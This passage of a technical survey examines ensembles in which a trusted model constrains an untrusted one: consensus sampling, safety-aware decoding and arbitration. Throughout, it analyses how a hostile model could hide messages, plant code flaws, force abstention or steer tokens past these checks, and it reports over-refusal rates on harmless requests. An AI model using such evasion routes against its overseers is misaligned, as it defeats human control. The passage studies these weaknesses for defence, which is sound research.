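Vyas and colleagues had already proposed a veto on complete responses. Their method samples a response from the model, accepts it if the log-ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the safe model is at most a set limit, and otherwise resamples until one passes. This is reasonable for copyright, where most responses pass, but unlimited retries raise the probabilities of the responses that pass and can push them over the limit.

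Suppose the three tokens are three complete responses, and the ensemble accepts only those with a ratio of at most 2. U gives the first good response a probability of 0, the second 0.998 and the harmful one 0.002. The second good response has a ratio of 3.3, so the ensemble always rejects it. The harmful one has a ratio of exactly 2, so the ensemble accepts it. The ensemble is therefore certain to return the harmful response, after an average of 500 attempts, even though it never exceeds the permitted ratio. If it instead drew from T after the first rejection, the probability of returning the harmful response would be 0.3%.

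### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the number of attempts and returning nothing if all of them fail. Their algorithm takes $N$ models, of which it assumes that at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which. It runs for up to $R$ rounds:

1. It picks one model at random and has it write a complete response $y$.
2. Every model calculates the probability it gives to $y$, and the algorithm sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest.
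3. It returns $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest values divided by the average of all $N$.
4. If it rejects $y$, it starts the next round. After $R$ rejections it abstains.

Step 1 produces $y$ with a probability equal to the average over all $N$ models. Multiplying this by the ratio in step 3 cancels that average, so each round returns $y$ with probability

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)$$

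where $p_{(i)}(y)$ is the $i$-th smallest of the probabilities. An unsafe model can lower this number, but it cannot raise it above the average for the safe models, because the $s$ smallest values never average more than any other $s$ of them. Adding up the chances over $R$ rounds gives, for every set $E$ of harmful responses and every group $S$ of $s$ models,

$$P(E) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(E)$$

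The risk is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models. If two safe models each produce some harm once in a billion responses, then with twenty rounds the harm occurs at most once in 50 million responses.

By the same reasoning, an unsafe model can pass only limited information through the ensemble. Kalai and colleagues show that the procedure is equivalent to one that first draws $R$ responses from the safe models alone. The unsafe models then influence only which of these responses the procedure returns, or whether it returns none. A choice among $R + 1$ options carries at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits. For twenty rounds, that is 4.4 bits, far too few for a password.

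The algorithm is therefore useful against hidden messages and planted flaws that inspection cannot reliably detect. For example, a model without access to a particular 67-bit message would produce an image encoding it by chance only about once in $2^{67}$ attempts. Kalai and colleagues tested this case with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two of the three sources generated ordinary images, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 altered images.

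Picking a source at random would return an altered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts, though with so few prompts the true rate could still be as high as 12%. The algorithm abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The two ordinary sources were the same model with the same prompt, so they overlapped completely. The test confirms that the algorithm works as the theory predicts, but it doesn't cover the main practical difficulty, that separately built models may hardly overlap.

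### How often it abstains

Let $Z$ be the sum of $g(y)$ over all responses. Each round succeeds with probability $Z$, so the algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for the given models, any rule that abstains less often than this algorithm must have a higher worst-case risk.

An unsafe minority cannot force $Z$ to zero if the safe models overlap. Suppose two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2. For any response, only the unsafe model's probability can be lower than both safe ones, so the second smallest probability is at least as large as the smaller safe one. The average of the two smallest is therefore at least half of the smaller safe probability. Summing over all responses gives $Z \ge 0.2/2 = 0.1$, so the algorithm abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$, which is about 12% for twenty rounds and 0.5% for fifty.

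With one trusted model, T, and one untrusted model, U, there is no safe majority. The rule then takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each response, and $Z$ is the overlap between T and U. The risk of harm is still at most $R$ times T's, but U can force the ensemble to abstain by putting its probability on responses that T would never write.

Treat the three tokens as complete responses again, with twenty rounds:

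| U's probability for the harmful response | Ensemble abstains | Harmful response | Share of returned responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 96% | 2.0% | 50% |

The probability of the harmful response never exceeds its limit of 2%. In the second row, however, half of the few responses that the ensemble returns are harmful. If a user or a program resubmits the prompt after every abstention, the chance of eventually getting the harmful response rises to 50%. An operator therefore has to make abstentions final or count every resubmission towards $R$.

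Another option is to return a response from T instead of nothing, which raises the limit only from $R$ times T's risk to $R + 1$ times. U can then reduce the ensemble to roughly T's usefulness but cannot shut it down. This fallback makes sense whenever an answer from T is better than none.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects to abstention for similar reasons. It points out that unsafe models can give good responses very low probabilities, which makes the algorithm relatively more likely to accept harmful ones. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. After $R$ rejections, it takes the candidates that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the largest sum of its $N - s$ highest probabilities.

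Making a final choice instead of abstaining makes the ensemble more useful but weakens the guarantee. The risk bound gains an extra term, $(1-Z)^R$ times the chance that the final choice is harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible, but with $Z = 0.1$ and twenty rounds the first factor is 12%, and with a tiny $Z$ it is close to 1. Up to $N - s$ models may also be unsafe, which is enough to supply all of the high probabilities that decide the final choice. Falling back on a trusted model is safer, but the operator must know which model to trust, which consensus sampling does not require.

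### Overlap over long responses

Two models can overlap heavily at each token but very little over a whole response. If each model puts 5% of its probability at every position on tokens that the other never uses, the overlap is 0.95 per token and $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, over 200 tokens. A trusted and an untrusted model with that overlap would need about 20,000 rounds to answer half of all prompts, and the limit on harm would then be 20,000 times the trusted model's risk.

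Multiplying the per-token overlaps in this way gives a lower bound, and milder disagreements reduce the overlap less. Suppose one model always gives two words equal probability and the other gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Their overlap per token is again 0.95, but over 200 tokens it is still about 0.48, because neither model assigns zero probability to text the other can produce. Sampling settings that remove improbable tokens move an ensemble towards the lower bound by turning small probabilities into zeros.

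Measured overlaps are usually below 0.95. An acceptance rate in speculative decoding is an average overlap per token, and Leviathan and colleagues found values from 0.53 to 0.89 when they sampled normally from pairs of small and large neural networks. These pairs shared an architecture, so models from different families may overlap less. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses 80% in its estimates for newer models. The table shows the floor for the whole response:

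| Overlap per token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

One reason for hope, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that a good model adapts to the text so far. For example, two models may differ in the punctuation they tend to use, but each may continue in the style the response has already used, so they need not disagree again at every sentence.

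They also suggest several ways to increase overlap. The most practical is to use consensus sampling for short, tightly specified answers. For a yes-or-no decision, two models overlap whenever they assign similar probabilities to each answer, and the method may work nearly as well for chemical formulas or factual identifications. An oversight ensemble could use consensus sampling to choose an action from a fixed list, but not to write the program that carries it out.

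Another suggestion is to have several large models write short hints for a small trusted model, which then writes the response. If the ensemble also applied consensus sampling to the hints, it would need overlap over only about ten tokens. But the small model must be able to use the hint, and its safety record must hold for prompts that contain one. A model that almost never sabotages code without a hint may sabotage it much more often when a hint recommends a flawed method.

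Large models could also act as gatekeepers that decide which of the small model's responses are valid. The ensemble then draws from T, restricted to a set $V$ of valid responses, so

$$P(E) = \frac{T(E \cap V)}{T(V)} \le \frac{T(E)}{T(V)}$$

If T produces a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, the ensemble needs about a thousand drafts per proof, and the risk can rise by a factor of a thousand. This is acceptable if T's initial risk is tiny and drafts take little compute. A mechanical proof checker would be better than a large model for deciding which drafts to accept, since it would leave the untrusted model no influence over $V$. The method cannot help with proofs that T would practically never write.

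Developers could instead train the large models to stay close to a small one while still giving valid answers. This would make honest models abstain less, but a hostile model could still force abstention unless a majority of the models were safe. Varying the instructions given to a single model would also produce high overlap, but the ensemble's members would then be likely to fail together.

The last proposal leaves the overlap low and relaxes the test. It multiplies the acceptance probability by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1, which raises the limit on harm by the same factor. Making up for an overlap of 0.00004 takes about 15 bits, which turns a one-in-a-billion risk into as much as one in 30,000, even with a single round. Kalai and colleagues argue that an adversary who does not know the safe models' distributions could not exploit most of this increase. This defence is weak in an oversight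 ensemble, because a capable untrusted model may predict a small trusted model very well, especially if the small model's weights are public.

### Asking a person

When the models in an ensemble disagree, the ensemble can hand the decision to a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analyse a system that does this while learning to imitate a human demonstrator, much like the cautious imitator in the previous section. The system starts with many possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight, which it updates whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it ranks the models by weight and keeps every model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and with the probability left over it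 asks the demonstrator to choose.

This is close to consensus sampling with $s = 1$, since both use the lowest probability without rescaling it, but the fallback is different. The demonstrator's choice is also new evidence, which reduces the weight of models that predicted badly. As those models drop out, the others agree more and questions to the demonstrator become rarer. Abstaining doesn't update an ensemble of fixed language models, so it will keep abstaining just as often on the same kinds of prompts.

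Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of the imitator asking the demonstrator for help falls towards zero over time. They also prove that events very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. Both results assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, and the second also requires the imitator to keep that model in its set. The upper limit on the imitator's probability of such events is weak, because it shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm as the demonstrator's probability falls.

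Their small simulation did much better than these bounds. The demonstrator chose restaurant features for three demanding clients of a travel agency, and the imitator had about 531,000 possible models of those choices. For one choice, the models it still considered gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so it used the lowest, 0.11. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked an average of about 487 questions. No client left in 20 runs. With $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$, the chance of ever discarding the correct model was at most about five in a billion, but the formal bound on the number of questions was far too large to be useful.

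Applying the same rule to every token a language model generates would overwhelm a person. With an overlap of 0.8 per token, the person would have to answer about 40 questions during a 200-token response. An untrusted model could also trigger a question at every token by disagreeing with the trusted one. Deferral is more realistic for a few consequential choices, such as whether to run a command. The system has to wait for the person's reply before it acts.

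In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's design, the human demonstrator chooses the action. Having the person approve or reject the untrusted model's draft instead may be quicker, but inspecting the draft cannot reliably reveal a well-hidden message or flaw. To prevent those harms, the person has to write the answer independently or use the trusted model's answer.

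## Deciding which model prevails when they disagree

A person can settle only a few of the disagreements between two models, so several methods leave the decision to a rule or to another model. In this process, called *arbitration*, the ensemble measures how much the models disagree, compares the result with a threshold, and gives one model more influence, or complete control, over the next tokens. Most of these methods aim to restore refusals of harmful requests by pairing a model that no longer refuses reliably with an "expert" that does. In an oversight ensemble, the expert would be the trusted model and the other the untrusted one.

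### Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

Chat models usually refuse in stock phrases such as "I cannot". A response that opens this way will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" will probably comply. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment. Safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *SafeThinker* that the distribution over later tokens is roughly what it was before the training.

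Models that reason before they answer may commit to refusing or complying even earlier. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a simple classifier that predicts with high accuracy whether the final response will be a refusal, using only the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning.

SafeDecoding, which Zhangchen Xu, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, acts only on the first few tokens. Its expert is a copy of the original model, fine-tuned to refuse more firmly. At each of these tokens, the method lists the *k* most probable tokens under each model and raises *k* until the two lists share a set number. It then scores each shared token as

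$$F(y) = U(y) + \alpha\,\big(T(y) - U(y)\big)$$

where $U$ is the original model, $T$ is the expert and $\alpha$ sets the expert's influence. After the opening, the original model continues alone.

A token has to be on both lists, so the original model can exclude the expert's top-ranked token by ranking it low. The expert can also exclude tokens, but less reliably, because *k* rises until enough tokens overlap, and a longer list may include tokens to which the expert assigns very low probability.

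### Switching when agreement falls

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, trained a much smaller expert, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to refuse even after a response has begun with harmful text. When they used this expert directly in SafeDecoding, a large $\alpha$ made the answers much worse, and a small one did not make them safe.

Their solution is to change the rule according to how often the models agree. The small model drafts three tokens at a time, and the large model reads them in one pass. The *match ratio* is the share of the last seven output tokens that the small model drafted and the combined distribution accepted. On harmless requests both models try to help, so the ratio stays high. On harmful ones the expert starts to refuse while the large model complies, and the ratio drops. The method has two modes:

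- **Intersection.** When the ratio is high, the candidates are tokens that rank highly under both models, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the large model's top few tokens are all missing from this set, the method uses the large model's own ten most probable tokens instead.
- **Union.** When the ratio is low, the candidates are the ten most probable tokens of each model, and $\alpha$ is 0.8.

The table shows how often the models produced harmful responses after an opening of 20 harmful tokens, and how the method affected GSM8K scores. For Llama 3.1, the expert was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

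| Large model | Harmful, no defence | Harmful, SafeDecoding | Harmful, match ratio | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 35% | 6% | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 31% | 5% | 32.3 | 26.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 69% | 69% | 10% | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | not tested | 6% | 81.8 | 75.2 |

A small expert can therefore add a safety property that the large model lacks, with a modest loss of mathematical ability. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 directly for the same property made it slightly safer than the expert did, but reduced its GSM8K score to 10.3. On XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the method raised Llama 2 7B's refusal rate only from 20.0% to 20.8%.

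The two modes offer very different protection. In the experiments, the method always chose the token with the highest score. In union mode that score is $0.2\,U(y) + 0.8\,T(y)$, so the large model can add at most 0.2 to any token's score. Whatever it predicts, it can overrule the expert's first choice only with a token whose probability under the expert is within 0.25 of that choice. In intersection mode the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and a sufficiently confident large model always determines which token is chosen. In the three-token example, where U gives the harmful token a probability of 0.90, the method would emit that token in intersection mode and the first good token in union mode.

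The large model also affects which mode applies. Every response begins in intersection mode, and the method first decides whether to switch modes after seven tokens. The initial threshold is 0.6, so five matches out of seven are enough to stay in that mode, and one harmful word among ordinary ones would not trigger a switch. The threshold then falls by 0.1 after every block of seven tokens in which the mode stays the same, because the two models' predictions become more alike as the text grows. After 42 tokens it reaches zero, and only a block with no matches would trigger the stricter mode. Wang and colleagues designed this schedule to keep answers useful. It suits requests that are harmful from the start, but it would do almost nothing to stop a harmful step late in a long piece of code.

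### Handing over to an expert

In SafeThinker, disagreement at a single token is enough to give full control to the expert, which is again a fine-tuned copy of the original model. A small classifier first sorts the requests. Clearly harmful ones get a fixed refusal, the expert answers apparently harmless ones, and uncertain ones go to both models. For these, the method computes the cosine similarity of the two models' next-token distributions over a set of candidate tokens. If the similarity is below 0.2, the method emits the expert's most probable token. Otherwise it averages the distributions, with a weight of 0.8 for the expert.

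The handover adds less protection than this design suggests. Setting its threshold to zero turns it off, because the cosine similarity between two sets of probabilities is never negative. With the handover off, 3.9% of the responses that began with ten harmful tokens went on to be harmful, compared with 2.1% at the usual threshold. Most of the protection must therefore come from the classifier and from the expert's large weight in the average.

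The three-token example shows why the threshold makes little difference. The similarity between T and U is 0.07, so the expert takes over and emits the first good token. If U gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, the similarity would be 0.22 and the two models' probabilities would be combined. The harmful token would then get 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.001, or 16%. Even if U were certain of the harmful token, the fixed weight of 0.8 on T would keep its probability to about 20%.

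Fang and colleagues also tested the expert alone on every request. On Llama 3 8B with the same ten-token openings, the original model produced harmful responses 81.5% of the time, the full system 3.3% and the expert alone 0.6%. An operator who already has such a capable expert has little reason to let the original model write anything. The full system is even more puzzling as oversight, because when a request is uncertain it intervenes in only the first two tokens, then lets the original model write the rest of a response that the classifier could not clear.

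*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a different measure, the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. This equals 2 × (1 − overlap), so for T and U it is 2 × (1 − 0.101), or about 1.8 out of a possible 2. The expert is the smallest model in the original's family. It influences the output only where the risk is sustained, and elsewhere the original model's distribution is unchanged. This avoids needless interference with ordinary text, but it also means the expert does not act on an isolated harmful token.

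### An expert that can only advise

A security expert for code has a harder task than a refusal expert, because it has to steer the program away from a flaw and still leave it working. In a method called CoSec+, a small model trained on secure code proposes each token, and the large model checks the proposal. With $S$ for the security expert and $B$ for the base model, CoSec+ accepts the proposed token $x$ if

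$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{B(x)}{S(x)}\right) > 0.3$$

and otherwise draws a token from the base model.

*CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this test favours an unsure expert. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.1, CoSec+ rejects the token when the expert gives it 0.9 (a ratio of 0.11) but accepts it when the expert gives it only 0.2 (a ratio of 0.5). In the extreme case, an expert with a nearly flat distribution proposes a random token, and acceptance depends on the base model alone.

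CoGate adds a check on the expert's confidence. It considers the proposal only if the expert's highest probability, or a measure based on the entropy of its distribution, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the base model chooses the token. Hu and colleagues tested this on CWEval, a set of programming tasks that checks whether a program both works and avoids a particular security flaw. The table gives the success rates with ten attempts per task:

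| Base model | Alone | CoSec+ | CoGate, highest probability | CoGate, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 7B | 29.6% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 30.2% | 33.4% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 41.0% | 44.2% | 49.4% | 56.8% |

With a single attempt, the Qwen model's rate rose from 13.6% to 19.8%. But the entropy gate did worse than CoSec+ on a separate security test with StarCoder 1B, where 37.7% of programs were secure with the gate and 56.4% were secure under CoSec+. The best threshold for the highest probability was around 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.1 the expert's interventions did more harm than good, and above 0.9 it hardly intervened.

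Both methods let the base model reject what the trusted side proposes, so the trusted side cannot control the output. When T is the expert and U is the base model, the ratios for T's two good tokens are only 0.07 and 0.17, because U gives each token a probability of 0.05. The ensemble rejects both and draws from U instead. Only the harmful token could pass if T proposed it. The harmful token's final probability is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.90, or just over 90%, marginally more than under U alone.

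This arrangement suits Hu and colleagues' purpose because their base models tend to write insecure code but usually give the secure alternative a reasonable probability too. For oversight, the roles would have to be reversed so that the untrusted model proposes and the trusted one checks, as in the vetoes of the previous section. The confidence gate would also need a different fallback, because an expert is least confident in unfamiliar situations and CoGate leaves those to the base model. An oversight ensemble could instead return nothing or ask a person.

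### Mixing the opening and judging the drafts

All of these methods need a shared vocabulary. AlignBeam, the method of Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), removes that requirement. It is for specialist models, such as medical or financial ones, that have lost much of their tendency to refuse during specialist training. The expert, called the anchor, is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general chat model. AlignBeam works as follows:

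1. It takes the anchor's 50 most probable next tokens, turns each into text, and splits that text with the specialist's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, that token becomes a candidate. By default, the method drops the others, which make up about 12% of the anchor's tokens when the models come from different families.
2. It scores each candidate with the average of the two models' probabilities and rescales the scores. The three best candidates start three separate drafts.
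3. It extends each draft in the same way, always taking the best candidate, until the draft has six tokens.
4. The specialist completes all three drafts alone.
5. A judge model rates each draft for harm from 1 to 5, and the method returns the safest one.

The researchers tested five models: medical, financial and mathematical specialists, and two general models without chat training. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of 22 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also had a separate classifier for each test decide whether the response was harmless. AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of direct harmful requests, while WildJailbreak hides the request in several sentences of other material. The table shows averages over the five models:

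| Test | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmless before | Harmless after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 38.1% | 91.5% | 66.5% | 97.2% |
| HarmBench | 25.9% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 89.2% |
| Sorry-Bench | 27.4% | 59.7% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 19.5% | 21.0% | 26.8% | 31.4% |

The improvement on direct requests is large by either measure. It also appeared when the researchers paired the same small anchor with a far larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, whose refusals on AdvBench rose from 16.4% to 87.3%. On WildJailbreak, however, refusals rose by only 1.5 points.

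Chawla and colleagues call the gain in refusals a lower bound on the true gain in safety, but the classifiers recorded smaller gains on the first three tests. Before the intervention, some responses were harmless only because they were incoherent, and the list of phrases did not count those. The list is also sensitive to wording. With a Llama model as the anchor, the classifier rated 99.6% of the AdvBench responses harmless, but only 7.1% of the responses contained a listed phrase.

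The anchor also passes on its tendency to refuse harmless requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rose from 11.0% to 22.3%. On XSTest they rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, although the version Chawla and colleagues used also includes requests that a model should refuse. Accuracy on mathematical and medical questions fell by only 0.4 points, but the researchers measured this with a single draft, no judge and a more permissive instruction to the anchor, so the figure does not show how much accuracy falls in the safer setting.

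The table compares these results with those of other defences, again for Llama 3.1 8B. LlamaGuard is a classifier that blocks prompts or responses it rates as unsafe. All figures are refusal rates, and the last two columns are for harmless requests.

| Defence | HarmBench | AdvBench | OR-Bench-Hard | JailbreakBench, harmless part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Written safety instruction | 10.2% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 10.0% |
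| Fixed refusal as the opening | 82.0% | 97.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| LlamaGuard on responses | 98.2% | 99.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| AlignBeam | 79.6% | 94.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

AlignBeam refuses fewer harmless requests than LlamaGuard, but on HarmBench it fails to refuse about eleven times as many harmful ones. As the third row shows, starting every response with the same refusal sentence and letting the model continue did about as well as AlignBeam, without a second model. Much of AlignBeam's effect must therefore come from the opening refusal phrase and the model's tendency to continue from it.

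Results for different opening lengths support this explanation. In a separate run with more weight on the anchor, refusals on AdvBench rose from 17.5% to 92.7% with three mixed tokens, and another seventeen tokens added less than five percentage points. The judge did not increase refusals of harmful requests, since removing it raised AdvBench refusals slightly, from 94.4% to 97.9%. Its main effect was to prevent the refusal of some harmless requests. Without it, XSTest refusals rose from 40.0% to 46.4%.

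### No limit after the opening

Let $M$ be the mixed distribution that produces the opening $z$, and let $U$ be the model that writes everything after it. For any set $E$ of harmful responses,

$$P(E) = \sum_z M(z)\,U(E \mid z)$$

If $U$ continues every opening with something harmful, then $U(E \mid z) = 1$ for every $z$, so $P(E) = 1$ regardless of what the anchor contributed to $M$. Mixing the opening works only because an ordinary model that has begun to refuse usually keeps refusing.

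Even some ordinary models do not keep refusing once they have begun a refusal. With six mixed tokens, the mathematical specialist would open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer, because its training had not taught it what should follow a refusal. Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens for this model, which made the problem rarer but did not remove it. A response that begins with a refusal and then gives the harmful answer still counts as a refusal under the list of phrases.

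Mixing can also make an already safe model less safe. When the researchers applied AlignBeam to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless responses on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. They suggest that the anchor disrupted the model's own processing of these longer prompts.

The judge sees the complete drafts, so it could in principle catch harm that comes after the opening. But if all three drafts score above the threshold for harm, AlignBeam returns the least harmful one instead of refusing, so the judge cannot block all three. The judge is also the same model as the anchor, so it probably misses much of what the anchor misses. Sabotage poses a more basic problem, because a flaw in a program triggers no refusal phrase and may lie hundreds of tokens into the response.

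### Predicting how a response will end

An arbiter that acts at every token needs to predict how an unfinished response will turn out. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a *value function*, $V$, the probability that the response will be safe if the model continues from the current text. The method draws several candidate tokens from the model and accepts the first one that keeps $V$ at or above a threshold $c$. In effect, it removes every token that would put $V$ below $c$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

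This filter comes with a bound on needless interventions. Suppose a model answers a certain prompt safely with probability $p$. Among the responses that would have been safe anyway, the share in which $V$ ever falls below $c$ is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$, which change as the text grows. Among responses that end safely, these odds start at $(1-p)/p$ and do not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever exceeds a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. The filter acts once the odds exceed $(1-c)/c$, which gives the bound. If $p$ is 0.95, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 5.3% of the safe responses, and a threshold of 0.8 at most 21%.

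With the exact value function, the filter would also limit harm. As long as some token always passes, every response it produces would have, at each point, a probability of at least $c$ of ending safely. This would hold for a hostile model too, because $V$ describes what that model would go on to do. But the limit is loose for serious harms, since a threshold of 0.9 still allows a 10% chance of an unsafe ending.

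But nobody knows the exact values, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate them with a small network that reads the generating model's hidden states. Hidden states are reasonable evidence about an honest model, but in an oversight ensemble the untrusted model would be producing the evidence about itself. SafeThinker's classifier has the same dependence. Einbinder and colleagues can recalibrate their threshold on real safe responses, which restores the bound on needless interventions, but they have no corresponding bound on the harmful responses that the estimate misses. If every candidate fails, their method outputs the one with the highest estimate, so it has no veto either.

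On three sets of prompts, the share of harmless responses rose from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5%, and from 86% to 92.5%. These settings allowed the filter to disturb between 45% and 85% of the responses that were already safe. The same Llama model labeled the estimator's training data for safety and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect that model's standards.

Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the estimates. Even with noise twice the natural variation, the shares were 94.5%, 87.5% and 89.5%. A threshold is robust to such noise because an error matters only when it moves an estimate across the threshold. Independent errors also partly cancel over many tokens. Errors that a hostile model might cause would not be independent, since they would all make harmful text look safe.

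### A reason for every token

The essay *An explanation for every token* proposes giving the whole decision to a second language model. The first model supplies its five most probable tokens with their probabilities. The second model reads them in context, explains in writing which is best, and then chooses one. In the demonstration, GPT-4 chose among tokens supplied by an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Asked for the capital of France, the older model gave "The" a probability of 99.4% and "Paris" 0.4%. GPT-4 reasoned that "Paris" was the answer and chose it.

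Here the trusted model controls the output. It can consider the probability the untrusted model gives a token, but can overrule it however high it is. In the essay's version, the trusted model can also stop the response, or suggest its own token when all five options are bad. Otherwise, an untrusted model could force a harmful choice by offering five harmful tokens.

Explaining each token made generation 100 to 1,000 times slower, and the output was often worse than either model would have produced alone. In one example, GPT-4 rejected a correct line of code and introduced an error that the first model could not repair. However, the choices always matched the explanations in the author's tests. The author suggests that the method could make it safe to use a powerful untrusted model under a weaker trusted one, because a single token gives the stronger model little room to manipulate the weaker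 one.

The demonstration could not test that idea because the choosing model was the stronger of the two. The limit of one token at a time is also less strict than it sounds. A choice among five options carries up to 2.3 bits, or about 1,160 bits over 500 tokens, whereas twenty rounds of consensus sampling let through 4.4 bits per response. An untrusted model that influences which five tokens appear could steer a long program towards a flaw through steps that each have a sensible explanation. Explaining each choice accurately does not help if the choosing model does not recognise where the sequence leads.

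### What the arbiter has to judge

Two models can disagree for many harmless reasons, such as differences in knowledge or phrasing. Wang and colleagues attribute their weaker results against some attacks on Vicuna to its conversational style, which differs from TinyLlama's. An arbiter therefore has to judge whether a disagreement concerns harm. It cannot do this from the two models' probability distributions alone, because a sabotaged program and a better proof could produce the same numbers. The arbiter also needs evidence about what the text would do, from a source that the untrusted model does not control.

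An arbiter that only measures similarity can still give a guarantee, but a weak one. Suppose the ensemble uses U's distribution when the sum of absolute differences from T is at most $d$, and T's distribution otherwise. Then for every set of tokens $E$,

$$P(E) \le T(E) + \frac{d}{2}$$

because two distributions can never differ on any set by more than half that sum. With $d$ set to 0.2, a token to which T gives one chance in a billion can still reach 10%. If that happened at twenty positions, the chance of at least one such token would be 88%. A limit on the ratio of the probabilities, such as a max-divergence budget, does not have this problem.

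Most of the rules in this section do not provide even the weaker limit throughout a response. They rely on the untrusted model to reveal a harmful intention by disagreeing often enough, to accept good advice, or to continue a refusal that another model began. These rules therefore fail the first condition of effective control, which requires the limit to hold whatever the untrusted model predicts. The high refusal rates are evidence about models that have lost the habit of refusing, but only weak evidence about a model that would exploit the rule.

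Arbitration can still be useful inside a limit that does not depend on it. Suppose the ensemble writes three drafts, each under a budget that lets no response exceed $2^k$ times its trusted probability, and an arbiter picks one. The result can be harmful only if at least one draft is, so

$$P(E) \le 3 \cdot 2^k\, T(E)$$

This holds even if the arbiter is incompetent or hostile. Suppose the trusted model produces a certain harm once in a billion responses and the budget allows a factor of 1,000. The limit is then one in a million, and the worst possible arbiter raises it to three in a million. The arbiter can therefore be chosen purely for its ability to recognise the best draft, and the untrusted model could do the job.

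## Shared errors and differences in ability

Every limit so far depends on the trusted model's probability of causing harm. An operator who relies on such a limit therefore assumes that the trusted model does not go wrong in the same cases as the untrusted one, and that a low probability from the trusted model is a sign of harm, not just of text beyond its ability.

The first assumption matters because tests usually measure how the trusted model performs on average, but the ensemble depends on how it performs when the untrusted model misbehaves. Suppose each model fails in 1% of cases. If the failures are independent, both models fail in 0.01% of cases, and the trusted model stops 99% of the other's failures. If the trusted model fails in 60% of the cases where the untrusted one does, both fail in 0.6% of cases, sixty times as many, and the trusted model stops only 40% of the other's failures.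 A hostile model that could predict where the trusted model fails would misbehave only in those cases, so both would fail in the same 1% of cases and the trusted model would stop none of the other's failures.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

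Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, including programs from different universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

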